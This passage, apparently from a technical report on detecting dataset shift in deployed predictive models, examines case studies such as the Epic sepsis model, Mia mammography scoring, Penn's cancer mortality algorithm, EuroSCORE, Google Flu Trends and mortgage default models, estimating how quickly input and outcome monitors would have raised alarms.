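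They can't explain the 410 additional alerts a day. The remaining patients may have been sicker. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care. In that case, the change was mainly a covariate shift, and the model may have been right to give more of them a high score. Or there may have been a concept shift, in which a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often meant Covid-19. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2021, gives the second explanation and calls the alerts "spurious".

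The evidence doesn't support such a firm claim. Wong and colleagues, writing four months later, acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the model's accuracy. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee and co-wrote both papers, mentions both explanations in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* gives some indirect support for a loss of accuracy. Among nine hospitals, the model did worse at those with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. But differences between hospitals are weak evidence about what happened within one hospital over a month.

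A review of patient records could have settled the question fairly quickly. Before the pandemic, about 12% of Michigan patients with an alert turned out to have sepsis. By the formula in the previous section, 9p(1 − p)/d², reviewers would have needed about 260 patients with alerts to detect a fall to 6%. The 24 hospitals together had five times that many such patients on a single day. However, the reviewers would first have had to agree on what counted as sepsis. Under one standard definition, a patient has sepsis if their organs are failing and their doctors suspect an infection, which is judged by whether the doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. A patient with severe Covid-19 could easily meet those criteria without having the bacterial sepsis that the hospital's procedures were designed for.

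The committee did not need to know the answer before pausing the alerts. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts can do harm when nurses have no time to respond to them. An alert-rate chart measures that burden directly, so it could have justified pausing the alerts but not retraining the model.

### A model that was weak from the start

The sepsis model's larger problem predated the pandemic. Researchers at Michigan checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

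None of the detectors described so far would have caught this failure, because they detect departures from the reference window, and the model was already this weak then. The definition of a harmful shift also excludes weakness that was present from the start. A chart of observed and expected events is a partial exception, but it can't reveal poor ranking.

The hospital needed a fixed standard, and it could have used Epic's own figures. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. With sepsis in 7% of stays, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.76 is about 0.043 after 620 stays, so a measured value of 0.63 would be three standard errors below 0.76. Michigan had that many stays in about five days. A check soon after launch could therefore have exposed the shortfall within weeks, once the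 patients had gone home and analysts had worked out who had sepsis.

But the result of such a check depends on how the outcome is defined. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and left out scores from after the doctor intervened. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. A hospital that used Epic's definition might have confirmed Epic's figures, partly because the model used signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance on data from before any tests or treatment.

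Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025. The new version also needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could start with far too many or far too few alerts, and its monitor would then use that number as its baseline.

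### A software upgrade on mammography machines

In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers tested Mia, a commercial program that scores each mammogram for suspected cancer and recommends calling the woman back for more tests if the score exceeds a threshold. They ran it retrospectively on images from 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019, so it never influenced anyone's care and nobody could have noticed a failure as it happened.

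They first found another failure that did not involve a change. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service called back 5.0%. The manufacturer then used some of the Scottish images to calculate a higher threshold. This lowered the call-back rate but revealed that the rate had jumped on four of the five mammography machines, each at a different date. Mia had not changed, but the researchers found from the technical information stored with the images that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

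| Women called back per month | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, lowest month | 8.3% | 23.8% |
| Mia, highest month | 13.2% | 38.6% |
| First human reader, lowest month | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| First human reader, highest month | 6.9% | 7.9% |

Mia's rate roughly tripled, while the human readers' rate hardly changed. The upgrade had evidently altered the images in a way that affected the program's results but not the radiologists', so a radiologist looking only at the images would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

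A chart of Mia's call-back rate would have found the change very quickly. For a typical rise, from 11% to 31%, the formula from the previous section gives

9 × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.20² ≈ 22 examinations

The smallest rise in the table, from 13.2% in the highest month before the upgrade to 23.8% in the lowest month after it, would take about 92 examinations to detect. Each of the four main machines was used to examine roughly 90 women a week, so a separate chart for each machine would have raised an alarm within about a week, and more typically within two days. The alarm would also have been easy to distinguish from ordinary variation, because the rate in every month after the upgrade was far above the rate in any month before it.

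Combining the machines in one chart would have lost much of this advantage, because the first machine to be upgraded supplied only about a quarter of the images at the time. In the least favourable case, the overall rate would have risen by less than 3 percentage points, and a combined chart would have needed nearly 1,500 examinations, or about four weeks, to detect the change. Charting each machine separately produces more false alarms, but with only five machines and a jump this large, the hospital could have set strict alarm limits without delaying detection much.

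Waiting for outcome labels would have taken far longer. The researchers counted a woman as definitely free of cancer only if her next routine screening, three years later, was clear and no cancer had appeared in between. Results for the women called back could arrive sooner, but only if the service examined them on Mia's recommendation.

A check of the software version recorded in the images could have raised an alarm on the first examination after the upgrade, or the engineers could have announced the upgrade in advance. Either warning would have been faster than statistical monitoring. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that a hospital's technical staff routinely report every change that could affect a model's inputs. Version checks also produce false alarms, since most upgrades presumably do no harm. They work best together with a chart of the model's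 outputs, which shows within days whether a particular upgrade matters.

Repairing the program would have taken longer than detecting the problem. The manufacturer needed examples of cancer from after the upgrade to set a reliable threshold for the new software. The first set contained so few that the researchers supplied 35 more. Routine screening found cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women, so a service would need around 4,300 examinations to collect 35 cases. Until then, the service could switch the program off or raise the threshold until the call-back rate returned to about 11%. Raising the threshold this way needs no labels, but it assumes that cancer is as common as before and that Mia still ranks the images correctly.

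The later results suggest that recalibration was enough. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first human reader. But it still called back 13.0% of the women in the test group, more than twice the reader's 5.4%.

### A cancer model that flagged fewer patients

The sepsis model and Mia both began to flag too many people. It is harder for staff to notice when a model flags too few, because nobody receives the missing alerts. At Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, an algorithm estimates the risk that a cancer patient will die within 180 days. Since January 2019, doctors have received a prompt to discuss the patient's wishes for future care when the risk is above 10%. Every Thursday, the algorithm scores patients for their coming appointments, using diagnoses, demographic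 data and laboratory results from the previous 180 days.

*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 appointments at 18 clinics from January 2019 to December 2020.

| | Before March 2020 | March to May 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine appointments | 0.01% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
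| No recent laboratory results | 17.7% | 19.8% | 24.1% |
| Flagged as high risk | 35.0% | not reported | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | about 12% | 11.0% |
| Died within 180 days | 7.4% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Share of deaths flagged in advance | 58.8% | not reported | 42.3% |

The last row of the table shows the model's true positive rate. Because it fell, doctors received no prompt for most of the patients who went on to die. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version of the same study, reports that neither calibration nor overall discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) declined markedly. An observed-to-expected ratio could also miss the problem. If the death rates and predicted risks in the table refer to the same appointments, the ratio was 0.56 before the pandemic and 0.58 in its later months. The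 model overestimated risk by a wide margin throughout, and a chart of the ratio would have shown almost no change.

The true positive rate can fall under these conditions because it depends on one threshold. If a patient's score falls below that threshold, for example from 12% to 9%, the doctor no longer gets a prompt, even if the ranking of patients stays the same. A hospital that acts on a threshold therefore has to monitor performance at that threshold as well as the overall measures.

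Part of the measured fall in the true positive rate may come from how Parikh and colleagues chose the patients. They compared people who appeared only before the pandemic with people who appeared only in its later months, and used each person's first appointment in the period. Patients in the later group had not visited these clinics in the 14 months before the pandemic, so many were probably new and had few laboratory results on record. The earlier group would have included many established patients. When the researchers used a random appointment for each person instead, the true positive rate fell less, from 71.5% to 59.8%. This selection doesn't affect the fall in the share of appointments flagged as high risk, because that share covers all patients.

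### What input monitoring would have shown at Penn

Parikh and colleagues published their findings in March 2022, two years after the pandemic reached Penn's clinics, and they mention no earlier complaint from doctors. Several signals had changed long before then. The most obvious was telemedicine, which rose from 11 appointments in the 14 months before the pandemic to 5,513 in the next three months. Almost any detector that tracked appointment type would have raised an alarm in the spring of 2020.

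That alarm would have been misleading about the cause. In the later months, average predicted risk differed little between telemedicine appointments (10.3%) and in-person ones (11.2%). It differed much more by whether patients had laboratory results, averaging 1.5% for those without them and 14.0% for those with them. The algorithm seems to have treated the absence of a blood test as a sign of good health. That may have been reasonable when doctors tested everyone who worried them, but during the pandemic some sick patients also went without tests.

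The size of this effect can be estimated from the averages. Before the pandemic, patients with laboratory results had an average predicted risk of nearly 16%. If the share without results had risen from 17.7% to 24.1% and nothing else had changed, the overall average would have fallen by about

0.064 × (15.7 − 1.5) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The actual fall was 2.2 points, so missing results account for roughly two fifths of it. Most of the rest comes from lower scores among patients who did have results. Parikh and colleagues could not fully explain those lower scores, and acknowledge that differences in how ill the patients were, such as how far their cancer had spread, may have contributed. A monitor of missing inputs would have led engineers to one important cause, but would not have fully explained the fall.

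That monitor would have raised an alarm under some tests but not others. In the later months, the rise in missing results was large enough to reach three standard deviations after about 320 appointments, and the fall in high-risk flags after about 440. Penn's clinics had nearly 10,000 appointments a month, so either signal would have been clear within days, or perhaps a week or two if repeat patients are allowed for. But the population stability index, calculated with two groups, is only 0.025 for the missing results and 0.02 for the flags, both far below the customary limit of 0.1 for even a small change. The rise in sepsis alerts from 9% to 21% only just reaches that limit. At Penn, the index with its usual limits would have given no warning except the one about telemedicine.

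Tests on the laboratory values would probably have been no more useful. Average haemoglobin was 12.09 before the pandemic and 12.10 in the later months, and the other averages Parikh and colleagues report moved little. The patients who had blood tests looked much the same as before, but fewer patients had them. Monitoring software that drops missing values before comparing distributions would have removed the main evidence of a change.

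The change also built up gradually. The algorithm looks back 180 days, so a blood test from January 2020 still counted in June. This probably explains why the share without results was only about 2 percentage points higher in the first three months and rose further afterwards. In the spring, a monitor would have needed about 3,000 appointments, or ten days of data, to raise an alarm. Seasonal variation and existing trends could have delayed it. Before the pandemic, the share of appointments flagged as high risk was already falling by about a quarter of a percentage point a month, so a chart with fixed limits would eventually have raised an alarm even without the pandemic.

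A warning from outcome monitoring would have come much later. Detecting a fall in the true positive rate from 58.8% to 42.3% takes only about 80 deaths, but the full results for patients seen in June 2020 were not available until December. By then, according to Parikh and colleagues, the scores had started to return to normal. Penn could have shortened the wait by counting only deaths within 30 days of an appointment and comparing them with 30-day deaths from the year before. But this would have left out many of the patients who benefit most from a conversation about future care, since those who die within a month are already very ill.

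An early alarm would have been useful because the remedy was simple. Penn could have warned doctors that a low score meant little for a patient without recent blood tests, or withheld the score. It would not have had to retrain the algorithm on data from a few abnormal months, which might have made the algorithm worse once ordinary testing resumed.

### Other hospital models during the pandemic

A model for predicting deaths after surgery had a similar mix of stable and falling performance measures. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes models from one hospital where about 1% of surgical patients died. In the first wave of the pandemic, the AUROC of the best-known type, XGBoost, barely changed, but the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged patients who die) and the true positive rate became far worse. When so few patients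 die, a model can rank most survivors correctly and still produce mostly false alarms, so the AUROC hides changes that matter to the doctors who receive the alerts. But the hospital had few patients during the first wave, and precision also falls when deaths become rarer, even if the model is as good as before.

Cabanillas Silva (2024) evaluated several other clinical risk models over multiple years and found neither a surge of alerts nor a loss of performance during the pandemic, although calibration shifted for some of them. These results help in judging the warnings at Michigan and Penn, because researchers chose to study those models after something had gone wrong. In the spring of 2020, a test on the mix of patients or the number of appointments would have raised an alarm at almost any hospital, including those whose models still worked. Alarms based on the share of patients flagged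 would have been more selective, because a model with no surge of alerts would not have set one off for flagging too many.

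## Would monitors have caught failures that built up slowly?

When a model fails slowly, outcome labels have time to arrive, so its owners can measure its errors directly while much of the harm can still be prevented. But each month looks much like the last, and often nobody can say which day the model broke. In the four cases below, labels took between days and two years to arrive. The three conditions for a useful warning are the same as for the sudden failures.

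### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually arrived about two weeks later, and the model was meant to fill that gap. Developers built the first version by choosing, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 official data points. They had to discard terms about high school basketball, which follow the winter season rather than the flu. This version missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google updated the model that year.

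The updated version of Google Flu Trends overestimated flu levels. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 analysis by David Lazer and three colleagues, opens with a February 2013 news report that Google's estimates were more than double the CDC's. Lazer estimates that they were 130% too high at that winter's peak. The overestimates had started much earlier. Google's figure was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011, and it was more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season.

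A very simple chart would have detected this. It adds 1 for each week in which the estimate turns out too high, subtracts 1 for each week in which it doesn't, and never falls below zero. If both kinds of week are equally likely and independent, a chart with a limit of h gives a false alarm every h(h + 1) weeks on average. A limit of 20 therefore gives one about every eight years. Only eight of the 108 weeks would have lowered the chart, so wherever they fell, it would have reached 20 by the 36th week:

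28 weeks too high − 8 other weeks = 20

Allowing two weeks for the CDC's figures to arrive, the alarm would have come by mid-May 2012, or in late January if the estimates for the first 20 weeks were all too high.

One week's error helped to predict the next, so false alarms would be more common than the formula implies. If an analyst had doubled the limit to 40 to allow for this, the alarm would still have come by the end of September 2012, before the winter with the largest errors and more than four months before the news report.

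Over the period that Lazer's team tested, Google's flu estimates were off by 0.49 percentage points on average, while a simple projection from three-week-old CDC data was off by 0.31. A chart comparing the two would have shown that users were better off with the projection.

Google could have repaired its model at any time, but it made no substantial changes until October 2013. One obstacle was that many people blamed the errors on alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13, which might have led healthy people to search for flu. That could explain one bad season but not two years of overestimates, and the same model had not made similar errors during the news coverage of the 2009 pandemic.

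Lazer's team think that Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could produce more flu-related searches for the same amount of flu, which is a concept shift. A monitor of search volumes alone could not have distinguished this increase from a real epidemic. Setting off an alarm for every software change would have been little better, because Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, more than one a day. Outsiders could see that the estimates were wrong, but they could not trace the cause because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model.

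Reducing the errors did not require knowing their cause, however. Lazer's team combined Google's estimates with delayed CDC data and continually corrected for recent errors, which cut the average error to 0.23 points, less than half the original. This kind of automatic correction works well when labels arrive within weeks. Google reworked the model, but "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick", the team's evaluation of the following season, found that it still had problems.

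### EuroSCORE

Heart surgeons use the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, or EuroSCORE, to estimate a patient's risk of dying after an operation. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, its developers collected their data between September and December 1995. The model was well calibrated at first. *European system for cardiac operative risk evaluation (EuroSCORE)* reports that 4.7% of the original patients died, compared with predictions of 4.72% to 4.95%. The first version, published in 1999, added up points. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, a second version followed in 2003 and used logistic regression because the points underestimated risk for the sickest patients.

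The model increasingly overestimated the risk of death as operations became safer. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 British and Irish operations between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average predicted risk was 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from about 0.76 to 0.37, while the model's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

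Surgeons usually know within days or weeks whether a patient has died in hospital, so label delay was hardly a problem. The formula from the section on outcome monitoring gives the number of operations needed to detect the initial gap between 5.6% and 4.1%:

9 × 0.056 × 0.944 / 0.015² ≈ 2,100

The national database gained about 610 operations a week, so a national chart could have raised an alarm within four weeks of its start in April 2001. A hospital with 1,000 operations a year would have needed about two years. This first alarm would not have proved that the model was drifting, because British surgeons may have had better results than the European average of 1995.

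Drift shows up as a fall from the model's starting ratio. If the ratio fell steadily, by about 0.04 a year, the audit year ending in March 2004 would have been the first to lie three standard deviations below the first year. This timing fits the historical record well. *Logistic, additive or historical* (Keogh, 2006), an editorial by the president of the British heart surgeons' society, mentions evidence from 2003 that EuroSCORE was starting to overpredict deaths. By September 2006 researchers had found that it overpredicted deaths in north-west England by a factor of two, and national data supported this finding.

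The choice of reference window would have mattered a great deal, because a monitor whose window moves forward in time can miss a slow failure. The ratio fell by only about two standard deviations from one year to the next, so a chart that compared each year with the previous one would probably have raised no alarm while the model's error grew. Monitoring the inputs would have had the same problem. Over the decade, the share of operations that were coronary bypasses alone fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. The population stability index, calculated with two groups, is 0.11 between the first year and the last, just enough to count as a small change, but only about 0.001 between successive years.

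An alarm based on the predictions would also have been misleading. The average patient was getting older and the average predicted risk was rising, so people would naturally have concluded that more patients would die.

The overpredictions did harm in at least two ways. BMJ's *EuroSCORE updated* (2012) notes that many discussions with patients about the risks and benefits of surgery relied on the score. A patient told the risk is 7.6% when it is really 2.8% may refuse a worthwhile operation. The score was also the standard for judging surgeons. In April 2006 the surgeons' society and a health regulator published results for individual hospitals and some surgeons, and all the results fell within the limits that EuroSCORE defined as acceptable. If the score predicted twice as many deaths as occurred nationally, a hospital whose patients died at twice the national rate for their level of risk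 would have looked ordinary, because its deaths would have matched the prediction.

Keogh, who also sat on the regulator's board, explains why the score was used despite the signs of drift. It was the only validated European model, most British units already used it, and everyone had agreed to it before the data were collected. The low ratio of observed to expected deaths was also welcome, since Keogh attributes it to better care. A low ratio counts as a success when a chart is used to judge surgeons, even though it means the model is failing by predicting too many deaths.

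Halving all the predictions would have corrected the average quickly. Keogh rejected this because the importance of individual risk factors had changed too, and because the score hardly distinguished between operations. In Britain in 2003, 1.3% of patients who had a mitral valve repair died, compared with 6.2% of those who had coronary surgery as well, but EuroSCORE gave both the same weight. These were good reasons to build a better model, but weaker reasons to leave the old predictions uncorrected in the meantime, because halving them would have reduced the error in the average without making the ranking of patients any worse.

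In *EuroSCORE II*, Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) describe collecting data for the replacement model on 22,381 patients in 43 countries between May and July 2010. They published the model in April 2012, eight years after a national chart could have shown clear drift and more than five years after Keogh's editorial. Among 103,404 operations between 2013 and 2019, the new model's quarterly ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* reports that researchers have now developed a EuroSCORE 3 to correct the calibration again.

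### The Veterans Health Administration's risk score

The US Veterans Health Administration calculates a Care Assessment Needs score every week for more than 5 million veterans in primary care. A logistic regression model estimates each veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The software then converts the risks into percentiles, so a veteran with a score of 90 or more is in the highest-risk tenth of patients. Several offices use this group to decide who needs extra attention and to measure the quality of care.

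Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied the version of the algorithm trained on 2016 data and deployed in January 2019. They recalculated the scores of 7.2 million veterans for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with outcomes the following March. The table gives their six measures for veterans with scores of 90 or more, with gaps filled in from the published counts. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged veterans who did not have the outcome.

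| Scores from December | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalised or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| True positive rate | 48.4% | 47.4% | 50.2% | 48.0% |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Precision | 18.3% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
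| F1 score | 26.6% | 26.5% | 23.9% | 22.0% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% |

Kolla and colleagues compared three periods. From 2016 to 2018, which they chose to represent gradual change, no measure moved significantly. From 2019 to 2020, their period for the sudden shock of the pandemic, precision fell by 1.4 percentage points and the F1 score by 1.9. The true positive rate fell by 2.2 points, but chance could explain that. Over the whole period from 2016 to 2020, precision fell by 4.0 points and the F1 score by 4.6, while the false positive rate and the negative predictive value each rose by about 0.4 points. The rise in the false positive rate amounts to 18,288 more veterans wrongly flagged. Accuracy and the true positive rate hardly changed.

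Neither of the two shorter periods covers the largest change, a 2.7-point fall in precision between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. This was about two thirds of the total fall. The pandemic can explain only part of it. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in late March 2020, so at most two or three weeks of them came after the pandemic had disrupted ordinary care. Admissions and deaths would have had to stop almost completely in those weeks for the pandemic alone to lower the outcome's frequency from 3.9% to 3.1%.

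Most of the lost precision follows from the lower frequency of the outcome. Because the score always flags a tenth of veterans,

precision = true positive rate × frequency of the outcome / 0.10

Even if the true positive rate had stayed at its 2016 value of 48.4%, the drop in the outcome's frequency from 3.76% to 2.97% would have lowered precision to 14.4%. The model's AUROC was stable, meaning it ranked veterans about as well as before, but fewer of them had the outcome and the model kept flagging the same number.

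It is less clear why the outcome became rarer. Kolla and colleagues found substantial shifts in 19 inputs, mostly between 2019 and 2020, including telehealth use, office visits, hospital stays and some laboratory results. Their own test doesn't support their claim that these inputs contributed significantly to the drift. When they retrained the model on the 2016 data without the suspect inputs, performance drifted just as much. The suspect inputs may still have contributed, since the remaining ones may carry much of the same information.

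Their averages give a rough idea of how much the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, which they did not measure. If only the mix of veterans had changed, a well-calibrated model's average prediction would have fallen along with the outcome rate. Between the 2018 and 2019 scores, the outcome rate fell by 0.8 percentage points while the average prediction stayed at 3.9%. This suggests a concept shift, or a change in how the records captured the outcome. Over the following year, both fell by 0.1 or 0.2 points, as they would if the inputs explained the change. On this reading, changes in the inputs account for at most about a quarter of the total fall in the outcome rate.

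Monitoring the share of veterans flagged would have been useless, because flagging by percentile fixes it at 10%. Monitoring the average predicted risk would have given little warning. A chart of observed and expected outcomes would have needed fewer than 6,000 veterans to detect the gap between 3.9% and 3.1%, and 5.6 million had scores. The only real delay would have been the 90-day wait for outcomes, so the alarm would have come by the end of March 2020 at the latest. It might have come months earlier, since the software produces scores every week, but data from one day a year can't show whether it would have.

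The administration owns the model and could have acted on an alarm. Recalibration, the usual repair, would have achieved little because it changes the predicted risks without changing their order, so the same veterans would have stayed in the top tenth. A better response would have been to flag fewer people, or to recalibrate the model and then select people by their predicted risk instead of their rank. The quality measures also needed correcting. One tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, but false positives rose from 61% to 69% of those recipients in two years.

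### Mortgage default models

In the early 2000s, US lenders increasingly sold their riskier mortgages to investors, a practice called securitisation. Rating agencies and investors used statistical models to predict how many borrowers would default. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that securitisation undermined these models.

A lender who keeps a loan has a reason to find out what the form doesn't record, such as whether the borrower is about to lose a job. Investors can't verify this *soft information*, so they pay according to what is on the form, mainly the credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. A lender who plans to sell the loan therefore gains little from asking further questions. Borrowers with the same credit score become riskier on average, because lenders no longer turn away those whose problems don't show on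 the form. In the journal version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) write that lenders have an incentive to make loans that rate well on the reported characteristics even when unreported ones are poor.

To test this, they fitted a logistic regression to loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans. They then used it to predict defaults within 24 months on loans issued from 2001 to 2006, when the securitised share averaged about 70%. The predicted rates in the table are the actual rates minus the average errors they report.

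| Loans issued in | Average credit score | Predicted to default | Actually defaulted | Actual ÷ predicted | All outcomes known by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 1.3 | end of 2003 |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 1.5 | end of 2004 |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 1.7 | end of 2005 |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 2.3 | end of 2006 |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 3.3 | end of 2007 |
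| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 4.3 | end of 2008 |

The last row understates the problem slightly, because the data stop in May 2008, before some of the 2006 loans were two years old.

Other results also fit the explanation. When Rajan and colleagues applied the same method to low-documentation loans issued in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation of such loans grew rapidly, the errors were below one percentage point and not significant. In later years, the errors were larger where soft information should matter most. For loans issued in 2006, a model refitted each year underpredicted defaults by 20.1 percentage points for borrowers with little documentation, compared with 9.8 points for those who had documented their income and assets.

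Falling house prices were the main rival explanation. They can't account for the errors on loans issued up to 2004, because national prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. But they mattered a great deal for later loans. When Rajan and colleagues gave the refitted model the actual change in house prices over the next two years, its average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans.

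Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, question whether securitisation is the right explanation. They studied loans issued between 2004 and 2016 and found that both logistic regression and machine learning models quickly became inaccurate on later loans. This continued after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the inaccuracy to changes over time in the link between borrowers' recorded characteristics and later events, such as changes in house prices. Their results show that such models can fail without securitisation, but it may still have caused much of the failure in the early 2000s. P(Y|X) changes under both explanations, so the consequence for monitoring is the same.

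A monitor of outcomes would have needed only about 600 loans to detect the error for 2001, and the sample includes more than 10,000 loans issued each month. The first 2001 loans reached 24 months in January 2003, so in theory the monitor could have raised an alarm early that year, in time to warn lenders before they issued most of the worst loans.

It would have been easy to dismiss, though, because the 2001 recession in the United States would explain a moderate excess of defaults. Actual default rates then fell for two years, from 16.0% to 11.9%, so the loans seemed to be improving. Predicted rates fell faster, and only a comparison of the two would have shown that the model was getting worse.

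The larger problem was that analysts could only learn the model's error two years late. In January 2006, the newest loans with complete outcomes were those from 2003, which had defaulted at 1.7 times the predicted rate. If an analyst had responded to the alarm by multiplying every new prediction by 1.7, the forecast default rate for 2006 loans would have risen from 7.7% to about 13%, but 33.2% of those loans defaulted. Even a perfect monitor with immediate recalibration would have removed only about a fifth of the error. The refitted model's figures don't account for this delay, because that model predicts defaults on 2005 loans from the outcomes of 2004 loans, which nobody knew until 2006.

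Analysts could have shortened the wait by comparing new loans' defaults in the first few months with those of earlier loans at the same age. Buyers already had a reason to track early defaults, since they could typically return a loan that defaulted within three months. But few loans default that early, and those that do are unusual. Rising house prices may also have postponed many defaults by letting struggling borrowers sell their homes or borrow more.

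Average credit scores rose, which suggested safer borrowers, but more borrowers provided little documentation, which suggested riskier ones. The most informative change was in the relationships between inputs. In 1997, the credit score and the relative size of the loan explained 3% of the variation in interest rates. They explained 20% by 2001 and 50% by 2006, as one would expect if lenders were ignoring everything else. The interest rate was an input to the model, so a detector that compares all inputs together could have found this change on the day the loans were issued. But the alarm would not have shown whether risk was rising or falling, because interest rates would also follow credit scores more closely if the scores had become better at measuring risk.

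It is also unclear whether anyone with the power to act wanted a warning. If rating agencies had foreseen the defaults, the safest mortgage securities should have had larger cushions against losses when the model's errors were larger. Rajan and colleagues found hardly any relationship between the two. In November 2007, after lenders had issued every loan in the table, the rating agency Standard & Poor's revised its model, raising predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

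### Label delay and the time to a repair

The table applies the three conditions to each case, in order of label delay. The alarm dates come from the calculations above and assume that someone kept a chart of outcomes against predictions.

| | EuroSCORE | Google Flu Trends | Veterans' risk score | Mortgage defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label delay | days or weeks | about 2 weeks | 90 days | 24 months |
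| Clear alarm possible | about March 2004 | January to September 2012 | by end of March 2020 | early 2003, for a small error |
| Early enough? | yes, before most of the drift | yes, before the worst winter | probably, for later quality reports | only for the small error |
| Distinct from ordinary variation? | yes, in national data | yes | yes | yes, but a recession could explain it |
| Who could act? | surgeons' society, regulator | Google | the administration | lenders, investors, rating agencies |
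| Known response | new model in April 2012 | reworked in October 2013 | study published in August 2025 | agency model revised in November 2007 |

Label delay determines how early an alarm can sound, but it explains little about how long people took to respond. EuroSCORE was among the slowest models to be corrected, even though its labels were among the quickest to arrive. Its users knew about the drift for years, so an earlier alarm would have helped only if they had agreed beforehand what level of error would require them to correct the score. Google could have corrected its estimates every week without any such agreement. The mortgage case was the only one in which labels arrived too late for even a prompt and competent response to work.

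## What happened when detectors were run on real hospital data?

The alarm dates in the last two sections are reconstructions from published figures. Several teams have run detectors directly on hospital records and images. Most used data collected years earlier, but a few ran their monitors while staff were using the model.

### Chest X-rays in the first wave of Covid-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. A neural network checked each image for 14 findings. Language software extracted ground-truth labels for the whole period from the radiologists' reports.

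The researchers monitored the network in two main ways. They tracked its AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings. They also compressed each image to 512 numbers, added the network's predictions, as in black-box shift detection, and used MMD to compare two samples of 500 images. Each sample came from a 30-day period, with a 30-day gap between the two.

Kore and colleagues found that AUROC hardly moved when Covid-19 arrived. The MMD test detected the start of the first wave and also its end, but late, and they don't state how late.

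The design accounts for part of the delay. If the patient population changes abruptly on day 0, the recent 30-day period is made up entirely of patients from after the change by day 30. The reference period starts to include them on day 60, and by day 90 the two periods look alike again, so the contrast is greatest between days 30 and 60. Because the reference period moves, a return to normal also looks like a shift.

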